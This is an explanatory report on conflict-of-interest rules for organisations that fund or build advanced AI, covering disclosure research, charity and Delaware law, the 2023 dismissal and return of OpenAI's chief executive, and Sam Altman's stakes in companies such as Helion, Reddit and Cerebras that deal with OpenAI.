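# Transparency and conflict-of-interest safeguards in organisations that fund or build advanced AI

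## What a conflict of interest is, and which rules apply to whom

A conflict of interest exists when someone who makes decisions for an organisation has a private interest that could sway a decision, whether or not it does. Companies, charities and governments have long had rules to stop people from profiting from such conflicts. These rules also apply to the organisations that fund or build advanced artificial intelligence (AI): companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, charities that fund AI safety research, firms that AI companies pay to test their models, and government technology funds. Lawmakers wrote almost none of the rules with AI in mind, and which ones apply depends on an organisation's legal form. An outsider who wants to know whether insiders are profiting from an AI laboratory will therefore find one set of documents if the laboratory is a charity, another if its shares trade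 on a stock exchange, and very little if it is a private company.

### The terms

Suppose a director of an AI company also owns a fifth of a firm that rents out data centres. She has a conflict of interest from the day the company starts looking for a data centre, even if it ends up renting from somebody else. She commits corruption if she abuses her position by steering the lease to her own firm at an inflated rent. People often confuse the two. A reporter who points out a conflict sounds as if he is alleging corruption, and the person with the conflict answers that she did nothing wrong, which may be true but doesn't remove the conflict. Outsiders can prove a conflict more easily than corruption, because share registers and board minutes are enough to establish that the conflict exists, while proving corruption requires finding out what the director did.

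The same example illustrates the remaining terms. Self-dealing means using a position in an organisation to make it do business with oneself, or with a business one owns, for personal gain. The director does this if she casts the deciding vote for the inflated lease. A related-party transaction is a deal between an organisation and its directors, officers, large owners, their relatives or their companies. The lease is one even if the rent is a bargain. Recusal means stepping out of a decision in which one has a private interest, so the director would stay out of the negotiations and leave the room for the vote. An independent director is a board member who has no job at the company and no tie considered able to compromise their judgement. A retired judge with shares in neither firm would normally qualify. It matters a great deal who decides whether a director is independent, and usually the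 board itself does. Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors to act loyally and carefully for the organisation or purpose they serve. The director breaches it if she argues for the higher rent because she will collect it.

### Safeguards, from the weakest to the strongest

Disclosure is the mildest safeguard. The director tells the board or the public about her stake in the lease. Those she tells can't later claim they didn't know, and an accountant or journalist can compare the rent with market rates. But disclosure alone doesn't stop her from voting, or the board from signing the lease despite the conflict.

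Recusal takes away a director's vote and, if she does it properly, her voice in the discussion, but it does not change what her colleagues know about her wishes. This is a small problem when she is one director out of nine. It is a large one when a chief executive is recused, because the staff who negotiate in his absence still depend on him for their pay and promotion. OpenAI has relied on recusal for its chief executive, Sam Altman, who has invested in companies that do business with OpenAI. Recusal also fails if the insider keeps reading papers about the matter. *Strayed from the Path*, by the law firm Sidley, reports that in *Dodiya v. Franklin*, a Delaware case from August 2026, the board knowingly let an insider with a conflict keep his access to confidential information about a deal. The court thought that this could amount to gross negligence.

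A stronger safeguard than recusal is to give the decision to directors or shareholders who have no stake in it, because they can take outside advice, bargain, and refuse. Their weakness is that somebody chose them, and where one person controls the company, that person probably influenced the choice.

Selling the asset goes further, since it removes the private interest. A weaker alternative is a blind trust, in which a trustee buys and sells without telling the owner what the trust holds. This suits a portfolio of listed shares, but it does much less for a founder's stake in a private start-up, because the founder knows the trust holds that stake until the trustee finds a buyer. Neither measure addresses friendships, old loyalties or the hope of a future job.

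Prohibition is the strongest safeguard because it bars a deal on any terms, so nobody has to decide whether the price was fair. But it also blocks good deals, such as a donor selling land to his foundation at half its value. And a strict rule that nobody enforces can do less than a mild one that investors and reporters watch closely.

### Does disclosure work?

Disclosure is a mild safeguard, but policymakers turn to it first. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah called its ubiquity the "one striking constant" across very different conflict-of-interest policies, from the accounting reforms of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act to the 2010 financial reform bill. The best-known evidence against relying on disclosure comes from an experiment in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins.

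In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore paired estimators with advisers. Each estimator guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for a more accurate guess. The adviser could examine the jar closely and suggested a figure to the estimator. Some advisers shared the estimator's interest because they earned more when the guess was accurate. The others earned more when the guess was high, and only some of their estimators learned how the adviser was paid.

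Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16.50 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Disclosure therefore added about $4 to the bias in the advice, and the estimators it was meant to protect discounted the advice by too little. Their final guesses averaged about $18, against $17 for estimators who were not told of the conflict and $14 for those whose advisers had no conflict. Cain and his co-authors offered two reasons for the added bias. Advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and they feel morally free to do so once the conflict has been disclosed.

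In later experiments, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined those two mechanisms separately and again found that the harm depends on listeners discounting the advice too little. Other laboratories have had better results with disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these favourable experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. In medicine, their main concern, a doctor with a conflict usually believes his own advice, so the patient has no lie to detect. The argument is reasonable, but it deserves some caution because Cain is defending his own earlier finding.

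Evidence on disclosure from outside the laboratory is mixed. American laws that make drug companies publish their payments to doctors are the closest thing to a large field test, and *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) collects several studies of them. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. The later federal law hardly changed the average payment, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that require public posting, payments grew for doctors who had been taking more than $100 and shrank for those who had been taking less, apparently because publicity deterred doctors with little to gain.

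How far these findings apply to a company's board is uncertain. The coin-jar advisers were strangers who would never meet their estimators again, whereas a director who misleads shareholders can lose a lawsuit or a reputation. The experiments do undermine the idea that a warning is enough for a listener who has no other information. Disclosure is more useful to someone who can act on it, such as an investor who can sell, a regulator who can open an inquiry, or a committee that can refuse the deal. Much of the law on insider deals uses disclosure this way, as a first step that makes stronger safeguards possible.

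### Charities

American charities are subject to two overlapping bans, which the Congressional Research Service traces to the common law of charity in *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026). Under the ban on private inurement, no part of a charity's earnings may go to insiders, meaning people with control or influence over it, whatever their title. The ban on private benefit also covers outsiders, but allows small benefits that are a by-product of charitable work. A charity that breaks either ban can lose its tax exemption.

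Because that penalty is so severe and falls on the charity instead of the insider, Congress added a tax on the insider personally in 1996. This tax applies to public charities, which draw money from many sources. Private foundations, which get their money from a few donors, have faced stricter rules since 1969. Before then, a foundation's deals with its donor had to be on normal commercial terms, a test that critics found subjective and unevenly enforced. Congress replaced it with a near-ban, taxing nearly any sale, lease or loan between a foundation and its insiders, even if the foundation gets full value. Insiders here include large donors, managers, their families, companies they control and certain government officials.

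| | Public charity | Private foundation |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the tax | The insider receives more than the charity gets in return | Almost any deal with an insider, fair or not |
| First tax on the insider | 25% of the excess | 10% of the whole amount |
| Further tax if the insider does not undo the deal in time | 200% of the excess | 200% of the whole amount |
| Tax on managers who knowingly take part | 10% of the excess, at most $20,000 a deal | 5% of the whole amount, at most $20,000 a deal |
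| An insider sells it a $1 million building for $1.4 million | $100,000, then $800,000 | $140,000, then $2.8 million |
| The insider sells it the same building for $1 million | Nothing | $100,000, then $2 million |

The main exception to the foundation ban is that foundations may pay insiders for their work, with tax only on the excessive part of the pay. If a public charity's board members who have no conflict approve pay or a purchase in advance, using proper market data, and record their reasons, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, must presume that the price was reasonable unless it can show otherwise. Social welfare organisations, which are tax-exempt and have more freedom to campaign, face the tax on excess benefits but not the foundation ban. A rich donor who makes grants through an ordinary company instead of a charity faces neither.

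Charities have no shareholders who could sue a disloyal director, so the law gives that job mainly to the state's attorney general, its chief legal officer. The attorney general supervises charities on the public's behalf and can demand records, take directors to court and seek the return of misused assets. Members of the public can read a charity's annual tax return, which lists certain deals with insiders, and can complain, but they can rarely sue. How closely a charity is supervised therefore depends a great deal on whether one elected or appointed official decides to investigate.

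### Delaware companies

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, as are most large American companies. When a shareholder of a Delaware corporation challenges an insider deal, the case goes to the Court of Chancery, a specialist business court that can cancel the deal or award damages. In 2025 the state legislature passed a bill, SB 21, that rewrote Section 144 of the Delaware Code so that the court can no longer order either remedy for many such deals.

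A deal with a director or officer needs only one of three safeguards: approval by disinterested directors who know the material facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence, approval by disinterested shareholders in an informed and uncoerced vote, or proof by the company that the deal was fair. Deals with a controlling shareholder, who has enough votes to decide what the company does, follow a similar pattern with tighter conditions. Either the approving directors must sit on a committee of at least two with the power to negotiate and reject the deal, or the terms put to shareholders must make the deal conditional on approval by the disinterested ones. The company needs both approvals only if the controlling shareholder is buying out all the others. This is the main change, because before 2025 a controlling shareholder generally needed both to avoid the court's own review of the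 price and the process.

The amendment also defined controlling shareholders and disinterested directors. An owner with less than half the votes is a controlling shareholder only if he can choose most of the board, or if he has at least a third of the votes and these, together with his managerial authority, give him power equivalent to a majority owner's. At a listed company, the court must presume that a director is disinterested if the board has found that he meets the stock exchange's independence test. A plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut that presumption, and the fact that a controlling shareholder nominated the director is not enough.

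A shareholder named Rutledge soon challenged the law. He claimed that Clearway Energy had overpaid its majority shareholder for a wind-power project, and argued that the legislature could not take away the court's power to remedy such a wrong. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the challenge on 27 February 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026). The decision was unanimous. In passages reprinted in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026), Justice Gary Traynor reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears claims of disloyalty and has lost only the power to grant a remedy once the company has obtained one of the approvals. That distinction may matter little to a plaintiff. Charles Elson, a retired law professor, told Bloomberg Government for *Delaware High Court Seals Musk-Induced Corporate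 Law Power Shift* that the ruling would encourage lawmakers to overrule the courts again, and that Delaware's appeal had always been that it was apolitical.

Two decisions since then give an idea of how much protection is left. In *Ayers v. Foley*, in June 2026, the Court of Chancery held that directors' fees, shared board seats, business relationships and joint investments in sports teams were not enough to rebut the presumption, according to *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). That matters in an industry whose directors often invest alongside one another. In *Dodiya*, in August, the court held before any trial that a deal did not qualify for the new protection. The law firm Debevoise, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026),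 describes it as the first decision on whether a deal qualified. The judge still dismissed the claims against most of the directors, because the company's charter shielded them from liability.

### Listed companies

Section 144 matters only once somebody sues, and people can't sue over a deal they don't know about. For companies with publicly traded shares, federal law partly fills that gap through Item 404 of the disclosure regulations of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The eCFR text, *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, requires a company to describe any deal above $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest, and to give that person's name, the nature of the interest and its approximate dollar value. Related persons are directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of the shares, and their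 close family, including brothers- and sisters-in-law. An ordinary job can count as such a deal. PwC's *Section 230. Item 404* reproduces an SEC staff example in which a company must disclose that it employs a director's child for more than $120,000 a year.

The company must also describe its procedure for approving such deals and list any that bypassed it. A company selling shares to the public for the first time must cover three financial years in its prospectus, which can therefore disclose deals that were private when the company made them.

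Item 404 leaves some conflicts of interest unreported. A director has no reportable interest in a deal with another firm if her only link to it is a seat on its board, or a shareholding that, combined with those of her own company's other related persons, is below 10%. A 9% stake in a very valuable supplier can be worth billions. Companies also need not report deals whose price they set by competitive bidding. For deals that must be reported, the rule requires a description but does not require the price to be fair. In November 2026, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed simplifying the rules on reporting executives' pay, including amendments to Item 404. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) that companies must follow the existing rules in the meantime.

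The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq also normally require a listed company's board to have a majority of independent directors, and require independent directors to oversee executives' pay and the choice of new directors. Both exchanges exempt controlled companies, in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, from these requirements. Controlled companies must still have an independent audit committee and report related-party transactions. But their shareholders can lose the protection of an independent majority when one owner has the most power to arrange deals between the company and himself.

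### Public funders

Public bodies that invest in technology have no shareholders or share price, and they face different checks. Government auditors can examine a fund's accounts and minutes without waiting for a complaint. Freedom of information laws let a journalist or a rival applicant request the documents behind a grant, although officials can usually withhold commercial secrets. Conflict-of-interest codes typically rely mainly on disclosure and recusal, requiring board members to declare their interests and leave the room when the board discusses their own companies.

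## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The board should have been an unusually strong safeguard, because it had complete legal authority over the company and no duty to its investors. The directors' complaint was mainly about Altman's honesty and only partly about money, but the two are connected because disclosure and recusal both depend on what an executive chooses to tell the board.

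### The structure in 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. The board later decided that gifts and grants would not pay for the research, and in 2019 it created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes the resulting structure. The nonprofit owned a small company that ran a for-profit partnership as its general partner. That company also managed a further subsidiary, in which Microsoft held 49%. The nonprofit's directors therefore controlled all of these entities, although the nonprofit apparently owned no more than half of the partnership. Investors and staff accepted a cap on their returns and signed papers warning that the company might never make a profit. The subsidiary part-owned by Microsoft also advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

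By late 2023, investors valued the business at $80 billion to $90 billion, Microsoft had pledged $13 billion, and employees were waiting for a sale of existing shares.

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; its president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, according to OpenAI (2023). Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, benefits humanity. OpenAI's charter states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in Confino, 2023).

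### The five days

Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, waiting for a Formula One race, when Sutskever told him on a video call that he had been dismissed. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article about the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. Sutskever and the three independent directors had made the decision without Brockman. Their public statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned within hours.

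Over the weekend the company's executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned. Murati asked the board for a fuller justification. The directors met Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. Altman set up what he called a "government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house and spent more than twelve hours a day on the phone, according to a *New Yorker* investigation that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Late on Sunday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

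Fortune (2023) reported that on Monday some 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, also threatened to leave. Murati signed their letter first. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

The board agreed on Tuesday to rehire Altman and Brockman, but neither regained his board seat at that point. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him, and D'Angelo stayed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Microsoft, which had not been represented on the board, received a seat as a non-voting observer.

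### What the directors say Altman kept from them

Toner gave her first detailed account in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright to the board. She gave several examples.

The best-known example is ChatGPT. Toner said the board received no warning of its release in November 2022 and, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, that the directors learned of it on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, supported her at the 2026 trial described below, testifying that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about a release without any communication with directors. Zilis works for a company owned by Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence needs some caution. OpenAI had presented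 ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people there expected it to become a mass product. That makes the omission easier to understand, but it was still a poor way to treat a board whose job was to oversee what the company released.

A second example comes closer to an ordinary conflict of interest. Toner said Altman described himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI, but never told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI told reporters in early 2024 that it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to set it up, that it meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. He gave up control that spring. Even if OpenAI's account is right and he did not stand to profit, he could influence which start-ups received money and OpenAI's support, and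 the board could not supervise an arrangement it didn't know about.

Toner's other complaints were about safety procedures and her own board seat. She said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, which summarises the *New Yorker* investigation, describes one instance. In late 2022 Altman allegedly told directors that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

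In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and she says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argued that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint loyal directors. Altman would have had three of the five remaining votes only if Sutskever sided with him and Brockman. Sutskever at one point supported removing Toner and had discussed it with Altman. But he testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, so Altman's majority would have been weaker than it looked.

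### The memos and the trial

Much of the evidence became public through a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor. He alleged that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The jury found that he had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether Altman was honest.

Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he said he did not send it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear". He sent it to the directors as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

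Sutskever's answers to OpenAI's lawyer showed that the memo relied heavily on Murati. She supplied most or all of the screenshots, as well as the claims that Altman had lost an earlier job for similar behaviour and that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. Sutskever had not checked either claim with the people involved. The memo also discussed whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo had to go before OpenAI's deployment safety board, and he conceded that he did not know whether it had done so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

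Murati's own evidence is firmer, and some of it predates the crisis. In September 2022 she wrote a memo to Altman alone about the "chaos and churn" that his constant panic caused. According to The Standard, when a lawyer asked whether she had thought him honest by autumn 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." She also testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She had still wanted him to stay because she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

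Both witnesses now run their own AI start-ups, which gives them some reason to think badly of a competitor. Sutskever also has a strong financial reason not to damage OpenAI, since he valued his stake in it at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Altman rejected the charge. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's team of "character assassination", and Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had always been honest in their direct dealings. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest, including his investments in companies that deal with OpenAI, and had sent a note listing them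 before the board updated its policy. But Taylor joined after the dismissal, so his testimony covers only what Altman told the new board.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board promised an independent review. A committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw it, and on 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs but, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, not the report itself.

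According to the summary, the old board's statement had accurately described its decision and its reasons. The board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down. Worries about unsafe products, weak security, the speed of development or the company's finances had not led to the dismissal, and neither had anything OpenAI told its investors, customers or partners. The directors had acted within their broad discretion, but too quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company. The summary also said that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

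OpenAI treated this as vindication, and Altman rejoined the board. The finding was narrower, because WilmerHale concluded that his conduct did not mandate dismissal but agreed that the board was entitled to dismiss him. The summary also contains no finding on whether Altman misled the directors about ChatGPT, the fund or the safety panel. Its passage on product safety does not contradict Toner, since a director can think a product safe and still object to false statements about who approved it. She had already said in December 2023, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety.

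Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had taken no part in the quarrel, which counts in their favour. But they owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had lied would have reopened it. Publishing the evidence, with confidential passages removed, would have let outsiders judge whether the overseers' position had affected the result. Alongside the summary, the board announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and three new directors.

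### Why legal power was not enough

The board relied on Altman, whom it supervised, for information about the company. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure needed the company's leaders to keep directors informed, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her saying that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner later told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that directors did not get the information they needed to make sure the company was doing the right thing. When directors began to collect evidence, it came from two executives who feared Altman's reaction. Secrecy protected the executives but also prevented the directors from testing their claims.

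The board acted in secret and then explained itself badly. Employees were told that Altman was gone and that he had not been "consistently candid", but they could not tell whether that meant fraud or a minor lapse. In a meeting with executives, Toner said that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible reading of the charter, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and not to keep the company alive, but it did nothing to reassure people whose jobs were at stake. Toner said she was responding to an OpenAI lawyer's "intimidation tactics".

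The employees also had a financial reason to object. Aprill and her co-authors remarked that the staff letter might have meant more if its signatories had not had an interest in cashing in on a valuation above $80 billion. This was a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove anyone's motive. Employees may have been loyal to Altman, or angry at the lack of explanation, and Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity. But bringing Altman back served employees' principles as well as their financial interests, so nobody had to choose between the two.

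Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. Despite their power to dismiss anyone at OpenAI, the directors could not stop staff from leaving, and without its researchers the nonprofit would have controlled very little. Microsoft had influence without a vote because it could employ the staff and already supplied OpenAI's computing power. Aprill and colleagues concluded that Altman had amassed so much influence that he, not the board, was in charge. After OpenAI said in 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control through a planned restructuring, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted that a future board could in theory dismiss him again, but judged this extremely unlikely because he now had a much tighter hold on the board.

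### Did the board simply act badly?

A less flattering explanation is that the structure was sound and the directors misused it. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale's criticisms also support this explanation. The directors named Murati as Altman's successor without first securing her support for removing him, although she had supplied most of the evidence. That was a serious mistake, and OpenAI's legal structure did not force them to make it.

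OpenAI's lawyer also raised a possible conflict of interest on the board. Toner had once worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Toner's paper had praised Anthropic, and Sutskever called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. After the dismissal, the board discussed handing OpenAI's leadership to Anthropic. Toner's ties to Anthropic are weaker than a shareholding, and the trial coverage contains no evidence that she stood to gain. Still, a board that expected its decision to be challenged would have been wise to keep a director with links to a competitor out of any merger talks with it.

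A more careful board could have hired outside lawyers first, put Altman on leave while they worked, and given him a hearing before voting. It would then have had firsthand evidence and an explanation to give staff. But preparing such an inquiry might have alerted Altman, which Sutskever thought would end the inquiry, and a finding against him would not have changed what employees and Microsoft stood to lose. The board's mistakes probably explain why it lost so quickly and with so little support. Even with a stronger case, though, it would have had to persuade people who could leave and take most of the company with them.

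## Sam Altman's investments in companies that deal with OpenAI

The conflict-of-interest policy that OpenAI's new board announced in March 2024 had to cover a chief executive, Sam Altman, whose fortune is in other companies, some of which have contracts with OpenAI. He owns no OpenAI shares directly. Outsiders had only a partial picture of his holdings until 12 May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI.

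### The exhibit

The list gave the fair market value of each stake on 31 December 2025. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), the largest was $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant. Altman also held $633 million of the financial software company Stripe, $258 million of Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs, and $3.2 million of the chipmaker Cerebras. The other five companies were Lattice, which makes software for managing staff, the device maker Humane, the AI software firm Software Applications, the drug developer Formation Bio, and Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by the end of 2025. Reuters put the total at more than $2 billion, and the three largest stakes add up to about $2.6 billion.

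The size of a stake is only a rough guide to the size of the conflict of interest. One more contract may hardly change the value of an established company like Stripe. Helion has no revenue, so its value depends on investors' expectations about its future customers, and a customer like OpenAI could change those expectations.

Altman's conflicts of interest are sharper because he owns no OpenAI shares. Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from April 2026, says that boards of listed companies typically bar top executives from taking large stakes in outside ventures and pay them partly in shares, so that they gain when the company does. If OpenAI overpays a supplier Altman has invested in, he loses nothing as an OpenAI shareholder and may gain as a shareholder of the supplier. He has other reasons to want OpenAI to do well, including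 his job and his reputation, and an incentive doesn't prove that he acted on it.

The exhibit also leaves out companies that have not yet made a deal with OpenAI. Altman built up stakes in hundreds of start-ups while he ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises new companies. The *Journal* reported that he has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line, which he uses to invest in more companies. In summer 2025 he approached the rocket maker Stoke Space, a holding of his that the exhibit does not list, about building data centres in space with OpenAI.

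### How a recused owner still gains

Suppose an executive owns a third of a supplier, and a contract with his employer raises the supplier's valuation by $3 billion. His stake rises by $1 billion whether or not he took part in the decision, so recusal may keep him from influencing the contract but does not reduce his gain from it.

The fraction in this example is realistic. Altman confirmed under cross-examination that he owns roughly a third of Helion, according to GeekWire, which followed the hearing on the court's audio feed. Private investors had valued Helion at $5.4 billion, so the $1.7 billion stake listed in the exhibit is a little over 31% of the company. The table applies that percentage to two later valuations without adjusting for the new shares Helion would issue in a funding round, which would reduce his percentage somewhat.

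| Valuation of Helion | Altman's stake | Gain over the exhibit |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion, the earlier private valuation | $1.7 billion | |
| $15 billion, the funding round that Helion was seeking in April 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.0 billion |
| $35 billion, the round that Altman asked OpenAI to lead | $11.0 billion | $9.3 billion |

These gains are unrealised. No company has yet shown that fusion can produce power commercially, and the owner of a third of a private company would struggle to sell the whole stake at the headline price.

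### Helion

Altman was a friend of Helion's founders. He recruited the company into Y Combinator and became its chairman in 2015. In 2021 he invested $375 million, three-quarters of a $500 million funding round.

Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed a first agreement in 2024, which gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy power in future, though it has never received any. Altman said he did not sign the agreement and was "recused from it on both sides". When Molo asked what recusal had meant in practice, he replied that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Other people therefore made the decision on a proposal that Altman had recommended to the board.

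Altman later made a much larger proposal, asking OpenAI to lead Helion's next funding round after Helion had fallen behind on its promises and was running short of cash. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) repeated the *Journal*'s figures of about $500 million from OpenAI at a valuation of about $35 billion. It also quoted the *Journal*'s report that the proposal had "unnerved" some employees, who stayed out of an internal chat channel about it because they worried that their messages might end up in court. Altman recused himself from the discussions.

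OpenAI did not join the round but obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035, roughly the output of 25 Hoover Dams, and Helion cited that contract to prospective investors, according to Business Today (2026). Helion cut its target to $250 million at a $15 billion valuation and expected Thrive Capital, an investment firm close to Altman, to lead the round. The power contract is probably the March 2026 agreement, the second that Altman was asked about in court. He said he knew of it but not its details. He also left Helion's board in March 2026, which Helion said would allow it to explore partnerships with OpenAI.

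A right to buy power costs OpenAI little, because OpenAI never has to use it, but it gives a company with no revenue a famous customer to show investors. The sum OpenAI pays is therefore a poor measure of what such a deal is worth to an insider. Nobody has established how much the contract contributed to the rise in the company's valuation from $5.4 billion to $15 billion, but if it accounted for even a tenth, Altman's share of that tenth would be about $300 million.

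### Reddit

Altman's stake in Reddit was worth more than $600 million on the day the company listed its shares in 2024. Because Reddit was listed, its SEC filings showed the stake at the time. In May 2024, Reddit and OpenAI agreed a content partnership, a data deal that Molo valued at $200 million.

Altman helped negotiate the deal. By his account, it grew out of mediation after a threat of legal action, and the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter. "We decided that the board would approve any final terms," he testified, and he said other people were in the room with him. Molo called this an "obvious conflict", while Altman described it as "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

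Altman stayed in the negotiation, so he did not recuse himself in the usual sense. He described approval by the board, which can be a good safeguard but protects against different things than recusal does. Directors who see only the finished terms can reject a bad price, but they can't easily tell whether a negotiator with no Reddit shares would have got a better one. The colleagues in the room might have noticed if Altman conceded too easily, but their careers depended on him. Based on the value of his stake on the day Reddit listed, each 1% rise in Reddit's share price was worth about $6 million to him.

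The legal threat partly supports his account, because it gave OpenAI its own reason to settle. But the threat doesn't explain why nobody else could learn the background and lead the talks.

### Cerebras

Reports of the price OpenAI agreed to pay Cerebras differ by a factor of two. Reuters called it a $10 billion deal in its May 2026 report on the exhibit. Cerebras valued it at more than $20 billion in the prospectus for its public share sale, dated the day after Altman's testimony. Both figures are for the same order, signed in December 2025, for 750 megawatts of computing capacity (measured by the electricity it draws). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Cerebras had just revealed the higher value, so the $10 billion is probably an earlier estimate that was still being reported. OpenAI's option to order another 1.25 gigawatts by 2030 doesn't explain the gap, because that order would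 be on top of the $20 billion.

Either sum was very large for Cerebras, whose 2025 revenue was $510 million. Investors paid $36.23 a share in September 2025, before the deal, $89.02 in January 2026, and $185 in the public sale in May. OpenAI's order was only one cause of the increase, along with a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and general demand for AI chips. If Altman kept his shares, his $3.2 million stake would have been worth between $6.7 million and $16 million at the public sale price, depending on which earlier price the exhibit used.

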